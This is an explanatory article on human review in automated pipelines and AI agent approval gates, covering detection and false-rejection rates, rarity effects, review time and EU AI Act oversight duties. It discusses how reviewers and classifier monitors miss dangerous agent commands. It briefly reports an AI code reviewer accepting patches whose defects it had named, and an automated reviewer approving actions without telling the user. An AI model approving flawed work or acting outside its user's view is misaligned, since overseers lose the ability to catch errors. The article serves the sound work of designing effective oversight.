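# Human review as a check in automated pipelines: cost, delay and reviewer error

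## What a human review step is and which quantities describe it

A human *review step* is the point in an automated pipeline where a person looks at a unit of output, called an *item*, and accepts or rejects it. Content moderation and document processing have review steps, as do many AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands, editing files or calling other software. An item might be a post, an amount read off an invoice, a code change or a command that an agent is about to run.

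Like a spam filter, a human reviewer can be described by how often they miss an error, how often they raise a false alarm and how fast they work. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a framework for testing software that reads financial documents, separates four outcomes of a review: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts a machine error, needlessly changes a correct output, or passes an ambiguous case to someone else. Counting these outcomes makes oversight measurable, which matters because the presence of a review step is, on its own, weak evidence of safety.

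### Forms of review

An *approval gate* holds an action until a person approves or rejects it. Every action waits for review, and an erroneous one does harm only if the reviewer approves it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the software that surrounds agent models, lists approval before execution as a common pattern. It also lists a looser variant in which the agent acts and a person inspects the result before the agent commits it or continues.

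*Escalation* is when an automated system sends an item to a person instead of deciding itself. Typical triggers are sensitive data, an irreversible operation, or a confidence score below a threshold. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) specifies that the system registers the pending decision with a person or another authority, sends a notification, suspends the agent, and resumes it only when the answer arrives. Escalated items should have a higher error rate than the raw output, but reviewers never see errors that set off no trigger.

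In *sampled review*, a person checks a random portion of the items. The rest pass unchecked, so the method stops few errors and mainly serves to estimate how many errors the whole stream contains. In an *audit*, someone reads the records of finished work. This can lead to a correction or a changed rule, but it happens too late to block an item. An *escaped error* is an erroneous item that a reviewer approved or that nobody reviewed.

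### Reviewing, doing and signing

A reviewer starts from an existing answer, which may look plausible, instead of producing one. This usually takes less time than doing the task but still requires skill. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, says a competent reviewer must be able to do the task unaided, and recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation.

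Reviewing an agent's actions demands more of the reviewer. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), approving an action requires judging each decision with expertise in the task, foreseeing unintended results, and keeping the agent's plan, current state and earlier actions in mind. The approver is often also the user, who has their own work to do.

Signing for accountability differs from reviewing, because a signature settles who answers for an item whether or not the signer examined it. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on review in fields such as patent examination and court filings, uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system without having meaningful control over it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that if the named owner of a decision cannot stop, revise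 or narrow the action, the organisation should give them that power before making them accountable. By the test in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing, even if the process document calls it review.

### The quantities and a worked example

For example, a pipeline might produce 2,000 items a day, of which 1% contain a serious error. If each review takes 3 minutes and a reviewer has 5 effective hours a day, one reviewer can check 100 items a day.

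| Quantity | Meaning | Example pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, *p* | Share of items reaching review that contain an error | 0.01 |
| Detection rate, *h* | Share of erroneous items that the reviewer rejects (the miss rate is 1 − *h*) | 0.70 |
| False rejection rate, *f* | Share of sound items that the reviewer rejects | 0.05 |
| Review time | Working time that one item takes at the intended depth | 3 minutes |
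| Capacity | Items that the available reviewers can check per period at the intended depth | 100 a day per reviewer |
| Utilisation, *ρ* | Review work arriving per period divided by the review work that can be done in it | 1.0 with 20 reviewers |
| Latency | Time from an item's arrival at review to the decision, waiting included | 3 minutes plus the wait |

Suppose people review all *N* items each day. Of these, *Np* = 20 are erroneous and 1,980 are sound. Reviewers catch *Nph* = 14 errors, miss *Np*(1 − *h*) = 6, and reject *N*(1 − *p*)*f* = 99 sound items.

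| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Sound | 99 | 1,881 | 1,980 |
| Total | 113 | 1,887 | 2,000 |

The share of rejections that are correct is *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*), which is 14 out of 113, or about 12%. Review cuts the error rate of released items from 1% to about 0.3%, but for each error it stops, it sends back about seven sound items for rework or argument. Most rejections are wrong because the 5% false rejection rate applies to 99 times as many items as the detection rate does.

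The result depends heavily on *h*, which designers often have to assume. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of when a company's agent is reliable enough to deploy, states an assumed success rate for human review and then varies it. Lowering the rate from 0.90 to 0.80 raised the average share of cases sent to people by 23 percentage points, to 76.3%. At 0.80, 311 of the 496 policies sent every case to review.

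The same quantities describe an automated check. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier handles most approvals. The classifier is a model that sorts proposed commands into acceptable and dangerous ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate* cites Anthropic's figures of a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false rejection rate, or *h* = 0.83 and *f* = 0.004. At those rates, the classifier would stop 16 or 17 errors a day in the example pipeline and reject about 8 sound items, so roughly two in three rejections would be correct. Nearly all of the gain in that proportion comes from the lower *f*. The miss rate is uncertain, because the paper's own test, on tasks with deliberately ambiguous authorisation, found a significantly higher one. The classifier is also faster than human review, since it doesn't depend on reviewers' shifts and Anthropic's *Auto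 mode for Claude Code* describes its effect on cost and latency as "small".

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also compares people with the classifier on the same commands. In its experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The experiment also measured *h* but not *f*, so it provides only half of the comparison. Even so, 13.6% is far below the example pipeline's value of 0.70, which was chosen for easy arithmetic and which a real team would have to check.

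### Why pipelines contain a person

Some judgements are hard to write down as rules. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, give the example of an instruction to delete all temporary files in a project directory. Whether that is safe depends on how the user has organised the project, and a list of forbidden commands does not include that information. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, make a similar point with passport data. A rule that lets an agent send the data only to recognised airlines does not work for someone who uses a specialist travel agency, or for someone who never wants the data sent.

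Wang and colleagues conclude that a person is indispensable with current models, because only the user knows what the user intended. The argument is sound about intent, but it does not establish that the user will notice when a command does something unintended, which is the ability *h* measures.

Accountability is another reason for human review. Naito analyses fields where no mechanical check can establish correctness and a person or an institution must answer for errors. If a second machine gives the verdict in these fields, someone has to certify work that nobody has examined. A review step can also be meant to build confidence more than to improve accuracy. *meta-pipe* (2026), a system that automates systematic reviews of medical research, has five mandatory human gates. The paper describes them as a way to build trust on new research questions, and treats whether they raise or lower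 the pipeline's accuracy as an open empirical question.

The law is the remaining reason. In the European Union's AI Act, Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems, a class that includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

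- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state.

With some exceptions, the article also requires two people to separately confirm each remote biometric identification. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The article sets no detection rate or minimum review time, and its general duty does not require a person to approve each output. A deployer could therefore give reviewers every listed power but only ten seconds per item. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine a related weakness, which is that responsibility for automation bias is divided unevenly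 between the provider who builds a system and the deployer who uses it.

These duties do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and machinery.

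### Where agent systems place the review step

Agent developers mostly decide where to place human review by considering how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), the system first uses rules to block dangerous actions, then uses rules to approve low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a middle tier for recoverable actions such as editing a file, where the agent proceeds and the user is notified and can reverse the change. If a reviewer does not answer, the guide recommends that the system send a reminder, fall back on a safe default or abandon the action.

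*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes such a scheme on a platform where agents help scientists run computing workflows. By default, the agents can read logs and work inside the user's project folders without confirmation, but they need it for changes elsewhere. Submitting a workflow always requires confirmation, even from users who have switched off prompts for routine commands. Other platforms let the reviewer do more than approve or reject an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a "watch mode" in OpenAI's Operator agent, which requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. It also describes a "return of control" in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which lets the reviewer do part of the task by changing an action's parameters before it runs.

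Surveys have found that human review varies between agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information up to the end of 2025. Command-line agents required confirmation for sensitive operations such as file edits and commands, while several browser agents paused only before high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. Six enterprise platforms could run agents on a trigger, such as a new email, with nobody involved during execution. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues found approval at run time in 15 of 21 production systems. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June and met frequent prompts in most of them. They also found that Claude's "Needs approval" setting sometimes let an automated reviewer approve an action without telling the user.

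Counting the products that offer a gate gives little information about how many actions pass through one. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and that users approve 97% of the prompts they do see. The company takes the high approval rate as a sign that users click reflexively. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, because the reviewers in the example pipeline approve 94% of items and still catch 70% of errors. The experiment with the swapped command is much better evidence, and so is the contrast with plans, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

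Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each action, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. By default, then, a person reviews actions only after repeated blocks, although Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft has argued for a similar arrangement in which only higher-impact or uncertain actions go to a person.

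*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that operators limit each reviewer's load and record queue age, time spent per item, override rate and the detection rate on *seeded errors*, which are known errors placed in the stream as a test. If the load exceeds the limit, the operator should slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

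## Missed errors and false rejections: skill, strictness and rarity

A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at telling errors from sound work, or by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory is a mathematical model that separates skill from strictness. See, Drury and colleagues write in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* that it is one of the two theories that researchers on industrial inspection use most.

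### Evidence, cut-off and sensitivity

Suppose each item gives the reviewer an impression of how likely it is to be wrong, and a single number *x* measures the strength of that impression. Erroneous items tend to produce higher values of *x* than correct ones, but the values vary within each group because items differ and perception is noisy. Embrey (1976), who applied the theory to factory inspectors, gives the example of someone who checks coins by their look, weight and the sound they make when dropped. A good coin can sound slightly off and a defective one can sound fine, so the distributions of *x* for good and defective coins overlap.

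The reviewer picks a cut-off *c* and rejects every item with *x* above it. The detection rate *h* is the part of the erroneous distribution that lies above *c*, and the false rejection rate *f* is the part of the sound distribution that lies above *c*. In the simplest version of the model, both distributions are normal curves with the same standard deviation. If that standard deviation is the unit of measurement and sound items have a mean of 0, the mean of the erroneous items is the *sensitivity*, written *d′*. Then:

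- *c* = −*z*(*f*)
- *d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

Here *z* converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.05) = −1.64. A reviewer with *d′* = 0 cannot tell errors from sound items. Moving the cut-off changes *h* and *f* together but does not change *d′*.

For the reviewer in the example pipeline, *h* = 0.70 and *f* = 0.05, so *d′* = 0.52 + 1.64, or about 2.17. Suppose a manager wants less needless rework and presses this reviewer to reject only 1% of sound items. The cut-off has to rise from 1.64 to 2.33, which lowers *h* to about 0.44. The reviewer is as skilled as before but now misses 11 errors a day instead of 6. The table shows four cut-offs for the same reviewer, using the example's 20 erroneous and 1,980 sound items.

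| False rejection rate | Detection rate | Errors caught | Sound items rejected | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.44 | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 14 | 99 | 12% |
| 0.14 | 0.86 | 17 | 277 | 6% |
| 0.35 | 0.96 | 19 | 693 | 3% |

A plot of *h* against *f* for every possible cut-off is a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each level of skill has its own curve, and a reviewer's strictness determines their point on it.

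A catch rate alone therefore cannot separate a reviewer's skill from their strictness. The 13.6% detection rate in Anthropic's swapped-command experiment could come from very different reviewers. If the testers rejected 3% of harmless commands, their *d′* was about 0.8, which is poor discrimination. If they rejected 0.1%, it was about 2.0, close to the reviewer in the earlier example, and their main problem was a strong habit of approving. Each case would need a different remedy.

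An approval rate alone is even less informative, because someone who rejected 113 items a day at random would have the same rate as the example reviewer but catch about one error instead of 14.

These calculations assume that the two curves are equally wide, which is often untrue. Embrey explains that people usually know better what a sound item looks like than what an error looks like, so the evidence from erroneous items varies more. He cites an example from Theodor in which one person worked under three conditions. The equal-width formula gives sensitivities of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, as if the person's skill had changed threefold. If the erroneous curve is twice as wide as the sound one, all three results fit a single sensitivity of 1.5. With the same widths in the example pipeline, *h* would fall to 0.57 rather than 0.44 when the reviewer tightens up. One pair of *h* and *f* is not enough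 to tell which assumption is right, but asking reviewers to rate their confidence in each decision provides more pairs, because each confidence level acts as a separate cut-off and adds a point to the ROC curve.

Sensitivity also depends on effort. If the example reviewer approves half the items unread and checks the other half as before, *h* falls to 0.35 and *f* to 0.025, which gives a *d′* of about 1.57. *d′* has fallen even though the reviewer's ability has not changed.

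### The best cut-off

How strict a reviewer should be depends on how common errors are and what each mistake costs. Let *M* be the extra cost of approving an erroneous item instead of rejecting it, and *F* the extra cost of rejecting a sound item instead of approving it. Write *e*(*x*) and *s*(*x*) for the heights of the erroneous and sound curves at evidence *x*. Among items with that evidence, errors and sound items occur in the ratio *p* · *e*(*x*) to (1 − *p*) · *s*(*x*). Rejection is the cheaper choice when

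*p* · *e*(*x*) · *M* > (1 − *p*) · *s*(*x*) · *F*

which rearranges to

*e*(*x*) / *s*(*x*) > *β*, where *β* = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [*F* / *M*].

The left side is the likelihood ratio, or how much more probable the evidence is if the item is erroneous than if it is sound. For two normal curves of equal width, it reaches *β* at the cut-off

*c* = *d′*/2 + ln(*β*)/*d′*.

When 1% of items contain errors, as in the example pipeline, a false rejection rate of 5% is the best choice if a missed error is about 29 times as bad as a needless rejection. If it is 100 times as bad, the reviewer should reject about 14% of sound items and will catch 86% of errors. The manager's target of a 1% false rejection rate makes sense only if a missed error is about seven times as bad as a needless rejection, which is hard to defend for errors described as serious.

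Embrey points out that a real inspector's cut-off depends on subjective judgements of how likely a defect is and how much each kind of error matters. An inspector who knows that a batch came from a faulty machine rejects more borderline articles. An inspector who knows that too many rejections could get a colleague dismissed may accept more of that colleague's borderline work. A reviewer can therefore weigh errors differently from the organisation. For example, a reviewer who has to argue with an engineer over every rejection is directly affected by false rejections, while a missed error may affect a customer instead.

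The formula also implies that a reviewer who minimises total cost will miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. If the cost ratio stays at 29 and prevalence falls from 1% to 0.1%, the best cut-off rises to 2.71, the false rejection rate falls to 0.3%, and the detection rate falls to 29%.

### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to decide whether a tool was present among overlapping, partly transparent greyscale photographs shown against visual noise. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

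If the searchers' sensitivity stayed the same, that rise corresponds to a cut-off shift of about 0.95 standard deviations. Under the cost-minimising rule, going from even odds to 99 to 1 should shift the cut-off by ln(99)/*d′*, which exceeds 0.95 for any *d′* below 4.8. The searchers probably became less strict when targets were rare, but not by as much as the rule would justify if the costs of errors stayed the same.

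Other researchers have found the effect in searches for letters, driving hazards, weapons in baggage images and abnormalities in mammograms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a study of ways to organise mammogram reading, notes that trained radiologists and security officers show it too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe gave mammogram readers the same cancers in two settings. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the readers missed 30% in ordinary clinical work and 12% in a set where cancers were common. The researchers caution in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that these figures do not give a hospital's overall miss rate, because the cases were specially chosen. The two rates can still be compared with each other because the cancers were identical.

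Researchers disagreed about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that many misses are slips. When nearly every answer is "absent", people give that answer too quickly, sometimes when they know a target was there. Participants who could correct their last answer caught their mistakes. If reviewers at approval gates make the same slips, giving them a few seconds to take back an approval would stop some errors from getting through.

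Slips cannot account for every miss, because people also search less when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that searchers look directly at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. A leading model therefore has two thresholds, one for how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target and one for how long they keep looking before giving up. If a reviewer gives up halfway through a code change, telling them to be stricter about doubtful lines would not help them catch errors in the half they didn't read.

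*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete test of whether sensitivity changes, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence moved the cut-off towards "absent" by a standardised effect of 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), which is very large. Sensitivity changed by 0.13 (−0.11 to 0.37), so the studies show no reliable loss of skill. Professionals shifted about as much as novices.

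The direction of the shift is well supported, but its size is less certain. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which can indicate publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of trials. Few went below 1%, although targets are that rare in many review steps.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that "absent" was correct. The laboratory results may therefore overstate the effect in workplaces, where people seldom learn the right answer straight away. Some experiments without feedback, including one on recognising cancerous blood cells, found no significant shift in either novices or experts. However, the mammography result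 suggests that the effect can still occur in ordinary work.

Attempts to remove the effect have had limited success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven manipulations that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was giving participants short bursts of searches with common targets and feedback. This also raised false alarms, as the theory predicts when the cut-off moves but skill stays the same. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that reward also diminished the effect.

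Seeded errors, called "probe trials" in this research, work differently. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) added trials with known targets to a search for rare ones and told participants afterwards how they had done. Participants missed fewer targets, but when there were two possible targets, the benefit depended on how often each had appeared in the probes. Eye tracking showed that the probes drew attention to the features of the probed target, without changing the number of objects people inspected or the cut-off. By analogy, seeding a review stream with wrong invoice totals might make reviewers better at spotting wrong totals but not much better at spotting wrong supplier names.

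### What happens when the pipeline improves

A more accurate pipeline sends its reviewer fewer errors, but the low-prevalence effect suggests that the reviewer will miss a larger share of them. Naito argues that, with generative AI, reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of those that remain. The table applies this argument to the example pipeline after a tenfold fall in prevalence, with the reviewer's cut-off fixed in one column and moved to the cost-minimising position in the other.

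| Per day | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 0.1%, same cut-off | Prevalence 0.1%, adjusted cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors reaching review | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Detection rate | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Errors caught | 14 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Escaped errors | 6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Sound items rejected | 99 | 100 | 7 |

The improvement is still worthwhile, since escaped errors fall from 6 a day to 1.4. But this is a drop by a factor of about four, and a designer who treated *h* as a constant would expect a factor of ten. The number of errors the reviewer catches falls by a factor of more than 20, so a team that judged its pipeline by that number would greatly overestimate its progress.

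Naito adds that higher accuracy can increase the volume of output. If the better pipeline handled five times as many items and the organisation hired enough reviewers to keep up, the reviewers would miss about seven errors a day, more than before the improvement.

The rarity of each kind of error matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 types of forbidden item. They spotted 92% of the types that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 types that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The overall prevalence of errors can therefore be misleading. If developers fix the common faults first, the reviewer will be left with the unusual ones, which people are worst at noticing.

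All of this evidence comes from tasks where people look at images or scenes. Reading a contract or a code change involves more reasoning, so the size of the effect could be quite different. The prediction about the cut-off still applies, because in any task with uncertain evidence it follows from how harmful each kind of mistake is and how likely an error is to be present.

### Error rates in industrial inspection

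Factories have measured human checking for longer than any other field. See and colleagues put the typical error rate at 20% to 30%, with misses much more common than false alarms. Error rates as low as one in a thousand apply mainly to very simple accept-or-reject tasks. For harder tasks such as liquid penetrant testing, where inspectors look for dye that has seeped into surface cracks, studies have found detection rates of around 50%. On production lines with defect rates near one in a million, See and colleagues consider human detection ineffective and recommend monitoring the process for the conditions that lead to defects.

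*Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports both error rates for the same people, which few summaries do. In its experiment, 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons programme examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly above the industry average of 80%, but they also rejected 35% of the acceptable ones. Those rates give a *d′* of about 1.42, well below the 2.17 of the example reviewer, who catches only 70% of defects. Under the equal-width model, the nuclear inspectors would have caught about 41% of the defects if they had kept false rejections to 5%. Their high catch rate came largely from strictness, which may be reasonable for weapon parts but would produce 693 needless rejections a day in the example pipeline.

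The inspection literature also gives reason to doubt that one value of *h* suits a whole team. In studies of airport screening with more than 1,000 security officers, individual differences often mattered far more than anything the experimenters changed. No test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy, so an employer cannot easily select good screeners in advance. Drury's *Integrating human factors models into statistical quality control* objects to the usual treatment of inspector error as constant, because both kinds of error change systematically with the quality of the incoming items, their complexity and the type of fault. The values *h* = 0.70 and *f* = 0.05 therefore describe one reviewer facing one mix of items.

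### People checking AI output

Studies of people who check AI-written text report a wide range of results. The PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes one of the clearest designs, a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025). Twenty primary care physicians each handled 18 patient messages with replies drafted by AI, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and between 13 and 15 participants failed to deal with the errors adequately. If 13 to 15 is the range across the individual drafts, the detection rate was between 0.25 and 0.35. Medical Economics' *pros and cons of ai patient portal messages* reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe.

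Rarity is a poor explanation for these misses, because 22% of the drafts were wrong. Automation bias is more likely, although the physicians may also have found some of the errors hard to recognise. The published figures don't include how often the physicians needlessly corrected sound drafts, so it is unclear whether they had trouble telling wrong drafts from sound ones or were inclined to approve whatever they saw.

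Other medical results are more favourable. *For the record*, a review of software that turns clinical conversations into notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were very common in those drafts, so reviewers had good reason to expect them. Many were also probably garbled words, which are easier to notice than a fluent but false statement. The same paper reports that omissions may be particularly difficult to find, because the reader has to realise that something is missing.

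For software, there is more evidence about people writing code with AI than about people approving it. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted security fixes, summarises several earlier experiments:

- Perry and colleagues studied 47 people and found that those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks while rating it as more secure.
- Sandoval and colleagues found only marginal differences among 58 people on a single task in the language C.
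- Asare and colleagues found that an assistant improved security on the harder of two problems.
- Serafini and colleagues gave 76 people a manipulated version of ChatGPT that recommended MD5, an insecure method, and found that warnings did not overcome their reliance on it.

The last of these experiments is the closest to a review step, because each participant received a known error and could reject it. Its results suggest that a warning banner is a weak remedy. The other experiments had mixed results, which suggests that the harm depends on the task. None of the experiments provides the two rates needed to calculate *d′* for a code reviewer, and the 13.6% from Anthropic's experiment remains the most direct figure for people approving an agent's commands.

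### Items on which competent reviewers disagree

Signal detection theory assumes that every item is either sound or erroneous before anyone reviews it, but many items do not fit that assumption. For example, two careful, experienced moderators can disagree about whether a sarcastic post breaks a rule against harassment.

The theory works well for one kind of disagreement, in which both moderators would rank a set of posts in the same order from mild to abusive but use different cut-offs. The organisation can then choose the cut-off it wants and train people to apply it. Confidence ratings help to reveal this situation, because both moderators' ratings will follow the same ranking even when their decisions differ.

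Disagreement about the ranking is harder to handle, because there is no longer a single scale of evidence. Suppose the official labels in the example pipeline count 20 items as erroneous, but a competent reviewer considers 6 of them acceptable. The reviewer catches 70% of the other 14 and rejects the disputed 6 only as often as any sound item. The measured detection rate drops to about 0.51, and *d′* from 2.17 to about 1.66. The reviewer appears less skilled, although the only difference is an opinion about what the rule means.

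Reviewers' measured miss rate depends partly on what the auditor counts as an error, as a small trial of AI-drafted hospital notes shows. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 drafts found one invented procedure and six omissions. Five of the six physicians who reviewed the invented procedure removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. Everyone would call an invented procedure an error, so the detection rate of five in six is informative, even though the sample is tiny. The omissions are harder to classify, because the same physicians left out the same items in 21 of 36 cases when they wrote notes by hand. An auditor who labels the omissions as errors will conclude that reviewers miss a great deal, but the physicians may simply have thought the details unimportant.

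Reviewers can also see a problem and approve the item anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested AI models, not people, on software patches that looked plausible but were wrong. At its high effort setting, one model accepted 28 wrong patches, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect. The model may have judged that the task did not require the behaviour in question. False alarms were similarly ambiguous, because most flagged behaviour that the official fix shared. A signal detection analysis would count the 16 reviews as misses, just like reviews that raised no concern. To prevent them, a designer would need to clarify the specification, because more careful reading would not have changed the verdict.

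Rarity can affect disputed items in the opposite way to clear-cut ones. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted stimuli from a continuous range into categories without feedback. When one category became rare, people widened it to include cases they had previously left out. Researchers call this *prevalence-induced concept change*. Feedback reversed the widening, and the effect was weak when Wolfe tested it with images of skin lesions. Several search tasks without feedback showed no reliable widening.

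For a review step, the likely direction therefore depends on how well defined the errors are. As a pipeline makes fewer errors, a person checking invoice totals may miss a larger share of them. A moderator who applies a vague rule and never hears whether a decision was right may start to reject posts that would have passed a year earlier, so *f* would rise even as the pipeline improved.

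## How reviewer error changes with time, load and repetition

The example reviewer catches 70% of errors when given 3 minutes per item. The same person will catch fewer with less time, and possibly fewer late in a shift, when a queue builds up, or after approving a long run of harmless items. The detection rate *h* therefore depends on working conditions, and a designer who treats it as constant will misjudge the pipeline when those conditions change.

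### Errors left after *t* minutes of review

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, a theoretical paper on workflows where people check AI drafts, use a simple formula for the effect of review time. Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that an item still carries an undetected error after *t* minutes of review. Then

*p*(*t*) = *p*∞ + (*p*₀ − *p*∞) · e^(−*κt*)

Here *p*₀ is the prevalence, the error rate before review. The floor *p*∞ is the share of items with errors that no amount of reading will reveal, perhaps because the items lack the information needed to recognise them. The constant *κ* measures the reviewer's skill at verification, meaning how quickly review reduces the remaining errors. The formula assumes that review reduces errors, that each extra minute helps less than the one before, and that some errors may survive any review.

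In the example pipeline, *p*₀ is 0.01. Suppose that review can never find a fifth of the errors and that each minute halves the rest, so that *κ* = ln 2, or about 0.69 per minute. Then

*p*(*t*) = 0.002 + 0.008 · 2^(−*t*)

and the detection rate is *h*(*t*) = 1 − *p*(*t*)/*p*₀ = 0.8 · (1 − 2^(−*t*)).

| Minutes per item | Chance that an error remains | Detection rate | Errors caught per day | Gain from the last minute |
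|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 0% | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.60% | 40% | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.40% | 60% | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.30% | 70% | 14 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.25% | 75% | 15 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.225% | 77.5% | 15.5 | 0.5 |
| No limit | 0.20% | 80% | 16 | – |

A reviewer given ten seconds per item, which the EU's AI Act would not rule out, catches about 9% of errors. A reviewer with twice the skill catches 70% when given a minute and a half per item, but still cannot catch more than 80%. To raise that limit, the designer has to change what the reviewer sees, for example by showing the purchase order next to the invoice.

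Bartolucci and Vivo chose the curve's shape rather than fitting it to data. That shape is doubtful for items that a reviewer must understand as a whole before seeing any error, such as a code change that spans several files. The first few minutes would then find almost nothing, and a cut from 3 minutes to 1 would do far more harm than the table suggests. The formula also leaves out false rejections. Time pressure will reduce these if a reviewer approves whenever time runs out, and increase them if a reviewer rejects when unsure.

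### Evidence on time per item

The US patent office is a rare case in which an employer changed the review time and researchers could observe the result. A patent examiner reads an application, searches for earlier publications and patents that might anticipate the invention, and then grants the patent or gives grounds for rejection. Because the law presumes that an application is valid, an examiner who finds no grounds for rejection must grant the patent, even if the search was too short to find any.

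In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) studied 1.4 million applications, comparing patent examiners with their own earlier records as promotions reduced the hours they were allowed per application. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours at pay grade GS-7 and 23.4 hours at GS-14. For simple tools, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2. Supervisors assign applications roughly at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners should not have received easier cases.

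Patent examiners granted more patents after each promotion. Their grant rate was 19 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7, or 11 points higher after allowing for years of experience. The average grant rate was 68%. Promoted examiners also searched less and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most time because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. Patents they granted after promotion were generally less likely to be renewed or cited, which suggests the additional patents were weaker.

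Growing experience does not explain the pattern well. The grant rate jumped at promotion and then drifted down among examiners who stayed at GS-14. If examiners had gradually become less rigorous with experience, it would have risen. Still, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) caution that it is very hard to separate the effects of experience and promotion, especially at the lower grades, where examiners are promoted quickly.

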